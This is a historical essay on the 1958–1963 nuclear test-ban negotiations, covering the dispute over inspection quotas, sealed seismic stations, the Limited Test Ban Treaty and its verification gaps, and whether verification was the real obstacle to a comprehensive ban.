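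On 19 March Tsarapkin accepted the magnitude limit and joint seismic research, provided that both sides also stopped smaller tests. Eisenhower agreed to pause them for a year and let his successor decide whether to extend the pause. The two main questions left for the leaders' summit in Paris in May were how long the pause on small tests would last and how many inspections each country would accept. Khrushchev had refused to discuss the number of inspections at any lower level. After Soviet forces shot down the U-2, the summit collapsed before the leaders could settle either question.

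The two sides had nearly agreed on the structure of a treaty, but probably not on the number of inspections. When the Soviet Union finally named a figure in July, it offered three a year without a veto; the American figure was 20. The delegations also disagreed about when inspections would begin. The Soviet Union wanted none while the first control posts were being built, which would probably take four years, while the Western powers wanted to start after two years.

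### How the figures changed

The table shows how many inspections a year each side would accept on Soviet territory.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | None, or 2 to 3 "invitational" visits; American accounts differ |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
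| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Dean (1963) explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the range of 12 to 20 came from a formula. Soviet scientists said that their country had no more than 60 unidentified seismic events a year, while American scientists expected more. The formula allowed one inspection for every five events, so 60 events would allow 12 inspections and 100 events would allow the maximum of 20. This let the two governments agree on a rule while their scientists still disagreed about the number of events.

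The Soviet Union rejected any such link between tremors and on-site inspections. In 1961 it also wanted a three-man body, instead of a single administrator, to run the control system, and by the summer it was again demanding a veto over inspection, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On 28 November, three months after resuming nuclear tests, it proposed a treaty with no international inspection. In April 1962 the United States and Britain still hoped that the Soviet Union would accept "the principle of international verification", according to a joint statement reproduced by HistoryCentral.

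In August 1962 the Western powers offered a new draft treaty that did not specify the number of on-site inspections. Their delegates said they would ask for fewer than 12 to 20 because Project VELA had lowered estimates of the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The draft let the opposing nuclear power choose which events to inspect. The non-aligned countries at Geneva suggested that an international scientific commission choose instead, but the Western powers refused.

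### The black boxes

At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, one of a series of meetings between scientists from both blocs, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested another way to reduce the need for inspectors. They proposed placing sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", on each country's territory, which would not require foreigners to live on site. Foster later described a design that could record both fast and slow seismic waves for two or three months before a courier collected the data. The boxes would also help analysts check the records from a country's own stations, which its government might have altered.

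On 28 September Khrushchev (1962) told Kennedy that the scientists seemed to be "already in agreement", so the governments could move quickly. But the two leaders disagreed about what the boxes could replace. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the system would need many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned, and a modest number of inspections. Kennedy (1963) later pointed out in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that none of the American scientists who signed the proposal represented the government or was a seismologist.

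The location of the unmanned seismic stations mattered as well as their number. In December 1962 Khrushchev proposed three sites in the Soviet Union, all outside its most active earthquake zones. Kennedy replied that stations there would help detect tremors but would do little to identify which were earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent for that purpose. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three sites.

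The Soviet Union still offered only three boxes when the private talks ended on 31 January. American officials thought seven might be enough, although their formal position, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), was ten. The dispute over boxes was probably easier to solve than the one over inspectors, since a sealed instrument could not move around and observe missile sites.

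### What Dean told Kuznetsov

On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He thought he was accepting an American offer, because Soviet diplomats had told him that Dean had suggested two to four inspections to Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy had hoped that Moscow would match this reduction in the American demand by raising its own earlier figure.

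Dean and Kuznetsov had met in New York on 30 October and 7 November. In Dean's account, Kuznetsov asked at the first meeting whether the United States could accept two or three stations and two or three "invitational" inspections, and Dean answered "emphatically no". At the second meeting Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same figures and reminded Dean that Dean himself had spoken of a "small" number of inspections. Dean explained that "small" meant nearer eight to ten than two or three.

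Foster gave the Geneva conference a different account, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*. He said that Kuznetsov had rejected all inspection on Soviet territory at both meetings, and that Dean had mentioned a small number at the first without giving a figure. The two accounts may differ because Foster did not count a visit by invitation as an inspection. Requiring an invitation would have let the Soviet government refuse a visit, much as a veto would.

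Both Americans agreed that Dean had said eight to ten on 7 November. Foster added that a Soviet diplomat had checked the figure afterwards with Dean's aide and repeated it correctly. This makes a simple mishearing unlikely, but confusion was still possible because the meetings had no interpreter. Dean had also suggested that very few inspections would be needed outside the earthquake zones, and he later said that only two of the eight to ten would be there. Kuznetsov might have mistaken that smaller number for the total. In April 1963 Kennedy, in another *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, called the matter an "honest misunderstanding".

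The misunderstanding left each government feeling that the other owed it a concession. Fedorenko complained that the Americans gave Moscow too little credit for accepting inspection again after rejecting it in 1961. Foster replied that the United States had halved the number of inspections it demanded since 1959, while the Soviet Union had never offered more than three. Fedorenko answered that if the United States could halve its figure, the original must have been baseless. This was partly true, since the early American figures had relied on bad earthquake data, but the argument gave the Americans little reason to offer another reduction.

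### What three or seven inspections could catch

Suppose 15 events a year remain ambiguous and three of them are secret nuclear tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose events at random and that an inspection always shows whether an event was a test. The inspectors then fail to detect any secret test only if they visit none of the three.

With three inspections, 12 events go unvisited. The chance that the first test is one of them is 12/15. If it is, the chance for the second test is 11/14, and then 10/13 for the third. With seven inspections, only eight events go unvisited. The chance of catching at least one test is therefore:

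Three inspections: 1 − (12/15 × 11/14 × 10/13) = 1 − 0.48 = 52 per cent

Seven inspections: 1 − (8/15 × 7/14 × 6/13) = 1 − 0.12 = 88 per cent

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but even with three, a country that cheated would face a roughly even chance of being caught. If it tested only once, the chance of catching it would fall to 20 per cent with three inspections and 47 per cent with seven.

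In practice the Americans would not have chosen at random. In February 1963 Foster told McCone, by then director of the CIA, to expect 40 or 50 unidentified events a year, of which intelligence might eliminate as many as half. Suppose that in the example intelligence correctly rules out seven of the 12 earthquakes. Eight events remain, and three inspections have an 82 per cent chance of catching a test:

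1 − (5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6) = 82 per cent

Seven inspections would be certain to catch one, because they would leave only a single event unvisited. Good intelligence therefore makes a small quota much more useful. But McCone warned that Foster was relying heavily on intercepted communications, and that the Soviet Union could cut these off by building land lines. Misleading intelligence could also send inspectors to the wrong places.

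The assumption that an inspection always finds a test is even more doubtful. Harold Brown, a physicist who advised the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that the probability of a successful inspection was "very small". Let *q* be the chance that inspectors find proof when they visit a real test. If they visit *k* tests, they miss all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With three random inspections, the chances of visiting no test, one, two or three are 0.484, 0.435, 0.079 and 0.002. If *q* is 0.5, the chance of catching a test is:

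1 − (0.484 + 0.435 × 0.5 + 0.079 × 0.25 + 0.002 × 0.125) = 28 per cent

The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Chance of finding proof at a real test site | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 52 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 28 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 6 per cent | 13 per cent |

Seven inspections that work half the time are only slightly better than three that always work. The search area, the right to drill and the accuracy of the seismic stations could therefore matter as much as the size of the quota.

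American negotiators also objected that they could not use a quota of three freely. Foster said they would have to save one inspection until nearly the end of the year, leaving two for the other months. Dean told Kuznetsov that three would amount to one, because after the first visit there would always be a debate about using the other two. A quota covering several years would have reduced this problem, since inspectors could have used more visits in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet one. In a joint letter to Khrushchev dated 15 April, Kennedy and Macmillan suggested exploring this idea (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). A newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), cited unnamed sources who believed the offer was 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, but the letter gave no such figure.

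### Why neither side gave way

As with Open Skies, the main Soviet objection was that inspection would allow spying. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that Western scientists who favoured inspection were trying to bring spies into the country. In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower and other American officials had hoped that inspection would place "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. Kennedy assured Khrushchev that he would not let inspections be used to gather other information, and offered to accept any reasonable precautions on the inspectors' journey to a site.

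Seven inspections a year would have exposed only slightly more Soviet territory than three. At 750 square kilometres each, seven would have covered 5,250 square kilometres, about 0.02 per cent of the Soviet Union, and three would have covered about 0.01 per cent. The Soviet limit is therefore hard to explain by area alone. The Americans would have chosen the sites, and one visit near a missile base could have revealed more than several in empty mountains.

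The American terms also gave Soviet leaders reason to expect further demands. Dean had told Kuznetsov that the number of inspections must bear a reasonable relationship to the number of unidentified events, and that new scientific evidence could change the number of inspections required. The Americans had already sharply raised their estimates of unidentified events in January 1959. If they did so again, the Soviet Union might have to accept more inspectors or take the blame for ending the treaty. A fixed number of inspections, not tied to a formula, would have protected the Soviet government from that risk.

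American officials needed a quota large enough to deter cheating and win the two-thirds Senate majority required for a treaty. Kennedy implied that Congress was one of his concerns when he told Khrushchev that inspection mattered "not just because of the concern of our Congress". The figure of eight to ten also had a plausible technical basis, since the old ratio of one inspection for every five events gives that range for Foster's 40 to 50. But if intelligence ruled out half of those events, the same ratio would give only four or five inspections. Foster thought six would be acceptable, and Kennedy was willing to consider five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

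They had not agreed on this, as the table shows for some of the main terms in early 1963.

| Term | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Right to inspect | Host cannot refuse a certified event within the quota | Kuznetsov had spoken of "invitational" visits |
| Places open to inspection | Earthquake zones and the rest of the country | Khrushchev's December letter implied earthquake zones only |
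| Search area | Probably 700 to 800 square kilometres | 200 square kilometres in the 1960 proposal |
| Black boxes | 10, perhaps 7 | 3 |
| Order of negotiation | Settle most procedures before the number | Settle the number before the procedures |

Kennedy wanted inspectors to have access outside the earthquake zones because a tremor where earthquakes were rare would be especially suspicious. If inspectors could visit only the earthquake zones, a government could evade inspection by testing elsewhere. Kennedy acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive defence installation, but he thought the two sides could work out an arrangement for such cases.

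Much of the deadlock came from disagreement over whether to settle the number of inspections or the rules for them first. Foster said it would be futile to agree on a quota if other rules could then block the inspections. Khrushchev thought the two sides could easily settle the rest once they had agreed on a number. His position also spared him from describing in detail how foreign inspectors would work in his country before he knew how many times they would come. At the January talks, the American and British delegates complained that the Soviet delegates would not explain their views on verification. According to the State Department, Fedorenko ended the talks on 31 January and moved the subject back to the Geneva conference, which American officials saw as an attempt to pressure Washington through the other delegations.

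In their April letter, Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that the difference between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve", but that the dispute over procedure had produced an impasse. When negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev said he would no longer allow even the two or three inspections he had offered in December.

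## The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the choice of what to ban

The Moscow talks continued after Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on 15 July 1963, because two weeks earlier he had proposed a treaty that needed no inspectors. It would ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each government expected to detect the other's tests with its own instruments, and leave out underground tests, which had caused the dispute over inspection. The negotiators finished the text in ten days, after failing for almost five years to agree on a comprehensive ban.

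### From "policeable tests" to Moscow

Some of the first Americans to suggest limiting a ban to detectable tests wanted to keep testing. In September 1958 Edward Teller, whose laboratory was developing small weapons, asked for a partial ban that would permit tests "that could not be detected by the system", as Burr and Montford recount. In January 1959 John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed banning atmospheric tests but allowing underground ones until the verification problems were solved. Secretary of State Dulles thought this would let the Soviet Union break off the talks and blame Washington. Macmillan objected in March that any permitted testing would be a loophole for countries seeking their first bomb.

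By April 1959 the Geneva talks had stalled over the Soviet demand for a veto on inspections, and the president took up the idea of a partial ban. Eisenhower (1959), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, proposed starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres. It would need a simplified control system but no automatic on-site inspection. According to Richards and Zavales, he called these "policeable tests" and included tests in the ocean. In a second letter, Eisenhower offered to widen the ban as fast as the two sides could agree on controls. Khrushchev refused, saying that the United States would go on testing underground and in space, and that all tests were policeable.

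The next offer also dropped the control system. Two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, Kennedy and Macmillan said in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* that they would rely on "existing means of detection" for atmospheric tests. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first of the new Soviet tests almost at once, although analysts could only guess at its yield. Khrushchev rejected this offer as well. In November he proposed a ban in the three environments without international controls, but tied it to an indefinite moratorium on underground tests. The Western powers would not accept another moratorium that they could not verify.

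On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties in Geneva. One banned all nuclear tests, and the other banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. James Goodby, an American diplomat, wrote most of the limited draft with his colleague Thomas Pickering. In interviews published by ADST, an oral-history association for American diplomats, Goodby recalls that he had concluded early that year that a comprehensive ban was unlikely. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear Tests* reported that Kennedy and Macmillan declared that tests in the three environments "can be effectively verified without on-site inspections". The United States offered to sign either draft. The Soviet Union rejected the comprehensive one because it required inspection and the limited one because it allowed underground tests.

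On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the three powers would hold talks in Moscow, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The promise did little to restrict American testing at the time. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* explains that officials expected a new Soviet test series soon, while the United States would not be ready for one until the summer of 1964. Officials preparing for Moscow still had low hopes for a partial ban, and some thought it would do nothing to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But on 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the three environments, and for the first time he did not also require a moratorium on underground tests.

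Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, and Macmillan sent his science minister, Lord Hailsham. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported assuring Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy. Khrushchev said this reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat, but Khrushchev thought it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Khrushchev also saw no need for the two sides' scientists to meet. The American delegation had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, who tried to see his Soviet colleagues but was told they were all away or unavailable.

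### What instruments could detect

The table shows how governments could monitor each environment in 1963, based mainly on Richards and Zavales and on Burr and Montford.

| Environment | Signals | Instruments | Known gaps | Banned in 1963? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Radioactive debris, sound, radio pulse, flash of light | Sampling aircraft, pressure sensors, radio receivers, light sensors | Very small tests; the 1958 experts designed their network for one kiloton and above | Yes |
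| Under water | Sound in the water, debris | Underwater microphones, sampling | Lakes and other inland waters | Yes |
| Outer space | X-rays, gamma rays, neutrons | Receivers on the ground; satellites from October 1963 | Very distant tests, or tests behind the moon | Yes |
| Underground | Seismic waves, sometimes leaking gas | Seismographs, air sampling | Small or muffled tests; confusion with earthquakes | Only if debris crossed a border |

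A test in the open air is hard to hide because it produces several independent signals. The fireball vaporises the bomb and carries its remains high into the air, where an aircraft can collect them on filter paper days later. The United States detected the first Soviet test this way in 1949. The mix of radioactive atoms shows that the explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves from an underground test cannot do. The blast also produces pressure waves too low in pitch for people to hear, which sensitive gauges can record thousands of kilometres away. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules, and the moving electrons produce a sharp burst of radio waves.

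The light comes as a double flash. The fireball shines brightly, dims for a fraction of a second while glowing air in the shock wave hides the hotter gas inside, then brightens again once that air becomes transparent. Lightning does not produce the same pattern. A government trying to hide an atmospheric test would have to suppress or disguise all these signals.

The experts of 1958 expected to detect ocean tests easily because sound travels so well through deep water. Space has no air to carry sound or form a fireball, but it also has none to absorb a bomb's X-rays, which spread in every direction until they reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere. The best place for a detector is therefore above the atmosphere.

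Paul Nitze's panel judged in 1962 that detection of atmospheric and underwater tests was adequate, but that tests in space or inland waters would be difficult to detect. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later recalled a military argument that the Soviet Union might test behind the moon. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that he considered it one of the more outlandish objections. Such a test was physically possible, but it would have required a rocket to carry the bomb and instruments there and a way to get the measurements back.

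To improve its ability to detect nuclear tests in space, the United States launched satellites under Project VELA, the programme that had paid for new seismographs. In August 1963 Adrian Fisher of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that their "mere existence" in orbit would show that the country meant to police every environment. The first two Vela satellites went up on 17 October, a week after the treaty took effect. They orbited more than 100,000 kilometres above the Earth and carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons.

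Even in the atmosphere, detecting a signal did not always identify the event or the country responsible. Later Vela satellites also watched the Earth for double flashes, and in September 1979 one of them recorded such a flash over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, while many intelligence analysts thought it was. No one found debris that settled the matter, and no government admitted to a test.

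### What the treaty says

The treaty has five articles and does not mention verification. It sets up no control commission, monitoring stations or procedure for complaints. Each government collects and interprets its own evidence. No one therefore had to negotiate inspectors' nationalities, search areas or voting rules, but a country without its own instruments had to trust what a stronger power told it.

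Article I bans any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments. The words "any other nuclear explosion" cover blasts meant to dig canals or harbours. According to the US State Department, George Ball, the acting secretary of state, told Kennedy that such blasts were hard to distinguish from weapons tests without additional controls. As in Antarctica, banning an activity whatever its purpose meant governments did not have to judge intentions. The Americans went to Moscow wanting an exception for peaceful explosions, and gave it up partly in return for a clause on withdrawal.

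Article I also bans an underground explosion if it causes radioactive debris "to be present" outside the territory of the country that conducts it. The Western drafters added this rule in 1962 to stop a government from covering a bomb on the surface with a little earth and calling the test underground. The rule also meant that other countries could collect evidence of a violation without permission, in their own air or over the high seas. Large countries had an advantage because debris had farther to travel before it crossed a border. Gas leaking from a test site in Nevada had to drift several hundred kilometres to reach Mexico, and much of the debris might settle on the way.

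The drafters set no minimum amount of debris, and this led to disputes over venting, the escape of radioactive material from underground tests. On 15 January 1965 a Soviet explosion of about 140 kilotons, intended to create a reservoir in Kazakhstan, threw debris into the air, and monitors detected some of it over Japan. When Washington protested, the Soviet government replied that too little had escaped to cause fallout abroad. The wording left room for this answer because the English text refers to "debris" being present, while the equally authentic Russian text refers to fallout, which suggests material settling on the ground.

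American tests leaked too. In December 1970 a test in Nevada called Baneberry opened a crack in the ground and released a large radioactive cloud. In the 1980s the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty by venting. Neither country withdrew over such leaks, probably because a little gas from an otherwise permitted test gave the testing country no military advantage. The disputes show that remote detection still required judgement, even when the measurements were good.

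Article IV lets a country leave on three months' notice if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The Americans wanted the clause to refer to nuclear explosions, mainly because they were thinking of Chinese tests. Gromyko refused, possibly because this would have implied that Moscow should do something about China. An earlier Soviet version used the phrase "extraordinary circumstances", which the Americans thought could mean almost anything. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* records that the two sides settled the wording by keeping the Russian and changing its English translation.

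Withdrawal is the treaty's only remedy for cheating. Baruch had wanted punishment that no veto could block, and the Soviet Union had refused to expose itself to a hostile majority. Under Article IV, a government that detected a forbidden test could leave and resume its own tests without proving its case to anyone. This was adequate for a test ban because each side kept its existing weapons. A secret test might improve the cheat's arsenal but would not leave the other side defenceless, whereas hiding a few bombs might have done so under the disarmament plans of 1946.

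### The Senate and the four safeguards

The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the US Senate to approve it. He also wanted the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In April they had argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons "only through an energetic test program in all environments". On 12 August they accepted the treaty on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

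- an extensive programme of underground tests;
- well-funded weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of monitoring other countries' tests.

Only the fourth safeguard concerned verification. The third made the right of withdrawal more credible, since leaving the treaty would achieve little if the United States then needed two years to prepare a test. Under this safeguard, the government kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for atmospheric testing until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. The first two safeguards ensured that the treaty would do little to slow American weapons development. Glenn Seaborg, McCone's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, supported the treaty but later wrote that the Chiefs' testimony had come "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

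At the hearings Teller urged the senators to reject the treaty, arguing that the country needed atmospheric tests to learn about the effects of nuclear weapons. He told them that if they approved it, "You will have given away the future safety of this country." John Foster, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, also opposed it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it on the condition that the government test vigorously underground. Hans Bethe regretted the lack of a comprehensive ban but thought the treaty was a useful first step.

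The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963, more than the 66 it needed. Richards and Zavales date the vote to 29 September, but that was a Sunday, and the State Department's chronology gives the 24th. Kennedy ratified the treaty on 7 October, and it took effect three days later.

### Less fallout, more underground tests

The treaty largely achieved its environmental aim. In 1962 the nuclear powers had conducted a record 178 tests, and scientists had warned that radioactive iodine might make milk unsafe. A survey of American children's teeth had found much more radioactive strontium-90, which the body takes up like calcium, in children born after the large test series. After the treaty, fallout began to approach natural levels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). A US government study in 2001 tentatively concluded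 that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

France and China refused to sign. Kennedy hinted to President de Gaulle that American help might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary, but de Gaulle would not accept help that limited how France could use its weapons. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific before stopping in 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Other countries could detect these tests but had no legal means of stopping a state that had not joined the treaty.

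The treaty did not slow weapons development much. Over the next three decades the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The first three nuclear powers had carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, fewer than one a week. Harriman had told Khrushchev that no country could acquire nuclear weapons without testing in the atmosphere. India disproved this in 1974 by exploding its first device underground.

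Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also weakened public pressure for a comprehensive ban, because it ended the most visible and alarming part of the arms race. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had promised in the treaty to keep working towards such a ban. In 1988 six countries tried to hold them to this by proposing an amendment that would extend the treaty to underground tests. But any amendment needs the consent of all three powers (Russia has since taken the Soviet Union's place), and the United States made clear at a conference in January 1991 that it would block the change.

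### Whether the detectable tests were also the easiest to give up

Both superpowers had reasons unrelated to monitoring to give up atmospheric tests. From September 1961 to December 1962 they had exploded more megatons than in any other period of similar length, so their designers had plenty of new results. Khrushchev told Harriman that there had been enough tests and the treaty would not stop the arms race or the production of nuclear weapons. American strategy was moving towards attacks on Soviet weapons, which needed fewer very large warheads. McNamara had advised Kennedy in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

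Still, the treaty had military disadvantages. The Joint Chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons, and the United States could no longer test in the atmosphere to catch up. Neither country could now explode weapons at high altitude to see how they would affect missiles and radar. Underground tests could replace some of this work but cost more. A comprehensive ban would have required the powers to give up much more.

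Fallout helps explain why the detectable tests were also the ones governments were willing to stop. Foreign laboratories could detect a test from its radioactive debris, and the same debris frightened people because it contaminated milk. An underground test that did not leak avoided both detection through debris and public alarm over fallout. Governments therefore faced the most pressure to stop the tests they could most easily monitor, which makes it hard to separate public pressure from ease of monitoring as reasons for the ban.

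The ban did not fully match the available monitoring. The treaty banned tests in space, although the Americans had judged them hard to detect and had not yet launched a Vela satellite. Space tests were expensive and neither side depended on them, so this gap was fairly easy to accept. The treaty also allowed all underground tests that did not leak debris abroad, including large ones, even though the Soviet test of February 1962 had shown that instruments outside the country could quickly identify an underground explosion of 40 to 50 kilotons. A ban based strictly on what each side could detect would have covered at least the largest underground tests.

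In December 1959, Harold Brown had proposed banning underground tests above 100 or 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on such a limit until 1974. One technical argument for waiting was that yields were difficult to estimate. But the Joint Chiefs had also made a large underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty, and a limit in 1963 would have restricted the tests that mattered most to them.

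## Whether verification was the deciding obstacle

Many accounts treat verification as the reason the early nuclear talks failed. On this view, the two sides would have reached an agreement if they had found a method of verification both could accept. This assumes that both governments wanted an agreement, that verification was the main issue still dividing them, and that their disagreement over it was technical, so that better instruments or a better inspection scheme could have resolved it.

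One way to test whether verification was the deciding obstacle is to imagine a perfect instrument, placed outside the other country's borders, that detects every violation and reveals nothing else. Such an instrument would have ended both the American fear of undetected cheating and the Soviet fear of spies. Any obstacle to an agreement that would have remained was not a problem of verification.

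### The Baruch Plan and Open Skies

In 1946, an instrument that could verify compliance without revealing anything else would have let the United States disarm without worrying about a secret Soviet bomb plant. It would also have let the Soviet Union comply without giving American bomber crews a list of targets. But it would not have changed Stalin's decision to build a bomb, or the size of the Soviet army in Europe that the American bombs were meant to offset.

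Zaidi and Dafoe identify weak support in Washington as one of the other causes of failure. General Groves and others thought the United States could give up the bomb only once somebody could enforce a ban on war itself, which they did not expect. Most officials were also not very worried about an arms race, so they had little reason to make sacrifices to prevent one. They expected to stay ahead because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and modern industry. Groves wrote in 1948 that it used "axle grease where we use fine lubricating oils".

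Zaidi and Dafoe also list changes that might have made agreement possible, none of which is a better method of inspection. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors. The two countries might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. Their leaders might have been far more afraid of an arms race.

Zaidi and Dafoe still treat verification as a serious obstacle. They find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as an existential threat. Verification was therefore probably enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, but so were other obstacles. The obstacles also reinforced one another, since American officials who doubted that anyone could find a secret Soviet bomb had one more reason to keep their own. Easier verification might have persuaded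 some of these officials, but it was very unlikely to persuade Stalin.

The claim that verification was the deciding obstacle barely applies to Open Skies, which set no limits on weapons and so left no violations to detect. A version that warned only of preparations for an attack would have answered Khrushchev's complaint about spying, but not his complaint that the plan left armaments as they were. SIPRI sees little reason to doubt that both governments were sincere in their views on whether inspection or disarmament should come first. If so, they disagreed about the purpose of inspection, and better cameras could not have resolved that disagreement.

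### American opposition to a comprehensive test ban

The claim that verification was the deciding obstacle is strongest for the comprehensive test ban. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev all seem to have wanted one at some point, and by early 1963 the most visible disagreement was over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. In August 1958 Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, the former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the commission's case for testing "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted that a ban carried some risk of cheating but thought the United States would be in more danger without one.

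Many of their subordinates wanted to keep testing. According to Burr and Montford, Strauss and senior Pentagon officials thought tests were necessary to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Edward Teller's laboratory at Livermore had small battlefield weapons to develop. Hans Bethe told Christian Herter in November 1958 that improving these weapons was not critical, because the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield". When Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still urged him to resume testing, arguing that the pause was delaying new weapons.

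Perfect verification would have addressed only part of this opposition. It would have shown that the Soviet Union was not testing, but a comprehensive ban would still have prevented American designers from testing. The ban would have forbidden the underground programme that the Chiefs later made a condition of supporting the limited treaty.

Kennedy also needed the Senate to approve any treaty. On 31 January 1963, the day the private talks on inspection ended, Teller presented a paper to influential Republican congressmen, arguing that accepting the Soviet terms would mean accepting an unpoliced moratorium. In March the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on the technical side of verification. The seismologist Carl Romney testified that the proposed system could detect most tests down to 1 kiloton in granite and 2 to 6 kilotons in tuff, but only down to 20 kilotons in loose alluvium.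 A Republican committee under Representative Craig Hosmer led much of the criticism. Richards and Zavales conclude that a comprehensive treaty would apparently have lacked the votes even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections.

The Senate approved the limited treaty by 80 to 19. If 15 supporters had changed sides, it would have fallen one vote short. That treaty had the Chiefs' support and allowed underground tests. A comprehensive treaty would probably have had neither advantage, and it could easily have lost 15 more votes. But some senators were worried about cheating, and better monitoring might have reassured them.

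The Soviet government had its own military reasons to test. Khrushchev was under pressure from his armed forces, and in late 1961 Semyon Tsarapkin said that his country had resumed testing because it could not let the United States keep its lead. By then the Soviet Union was proposing to do without international inspection. Khrushchev might have signed a comprehensive ban on those terms, but he could also make the offer safely, knowing that Washington would refuse.

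The records of the talks probably make verification look more decisive than it was, because Western leaders preferred that any failure be over verification. In January 1959 Eisenhower agreed that if the talks failed, the "breaking point" should be the control system. Two months later Macmillan wanted to "break on the question of the veto" rather than on new seismic data. In 1962, according to the Office of the Historian, Kennedy considered backing a British plan with fewer inspections because he was fairly sure Moscow would reject it and take the blame. A dispute over inspection was easier to explain to the public than a wish to go on testing. The leaders may well have cared about inspection too, but the time their delegates spent on it is a poor measure of how much it mattered.

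### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years with no agreed verification. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop if the United States and Britain did the same. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, while the Americans were a few weeks from starting theirs. Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a "gimmick". On 22 August, the day after the Conference of Experts ended, he proposed his own one-year pause, to start when the Geneva talks opened on 31 October. He made any extension depend on progress with a control system and other arms control measures.

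Khrushchev criticised these conditions but agreed to the talks. All three countries tested heavily in the remaining weeks, and the Soviet Union set off two more explosions in the first days of November. Nobody built the control system, yet the pause continued. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume tests, provided it gave notice, but he did not resume them.

By the summer of 1961 some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of testing in secret. Nobody has since shown that it did, although a small underground test might have escaped notice. The United States also kept some of its work secret. In 1960 and 1961 Los Alamos carried out experiments that each released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, and the US government did not count them as weapons tests.

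On 28 August 1961 the American delegate, Arthur Dean, offered to extend the proposed treaty to small underground tests if the Soviet Union would accept more control posts or inspections. Two days later the Soviet government publicly ended the moratorium by announcing that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first device on 1 September. The government cited as reasons the Berlin crisis and the tests that France, which had not joined the moratorium, had carried out since February 1960.

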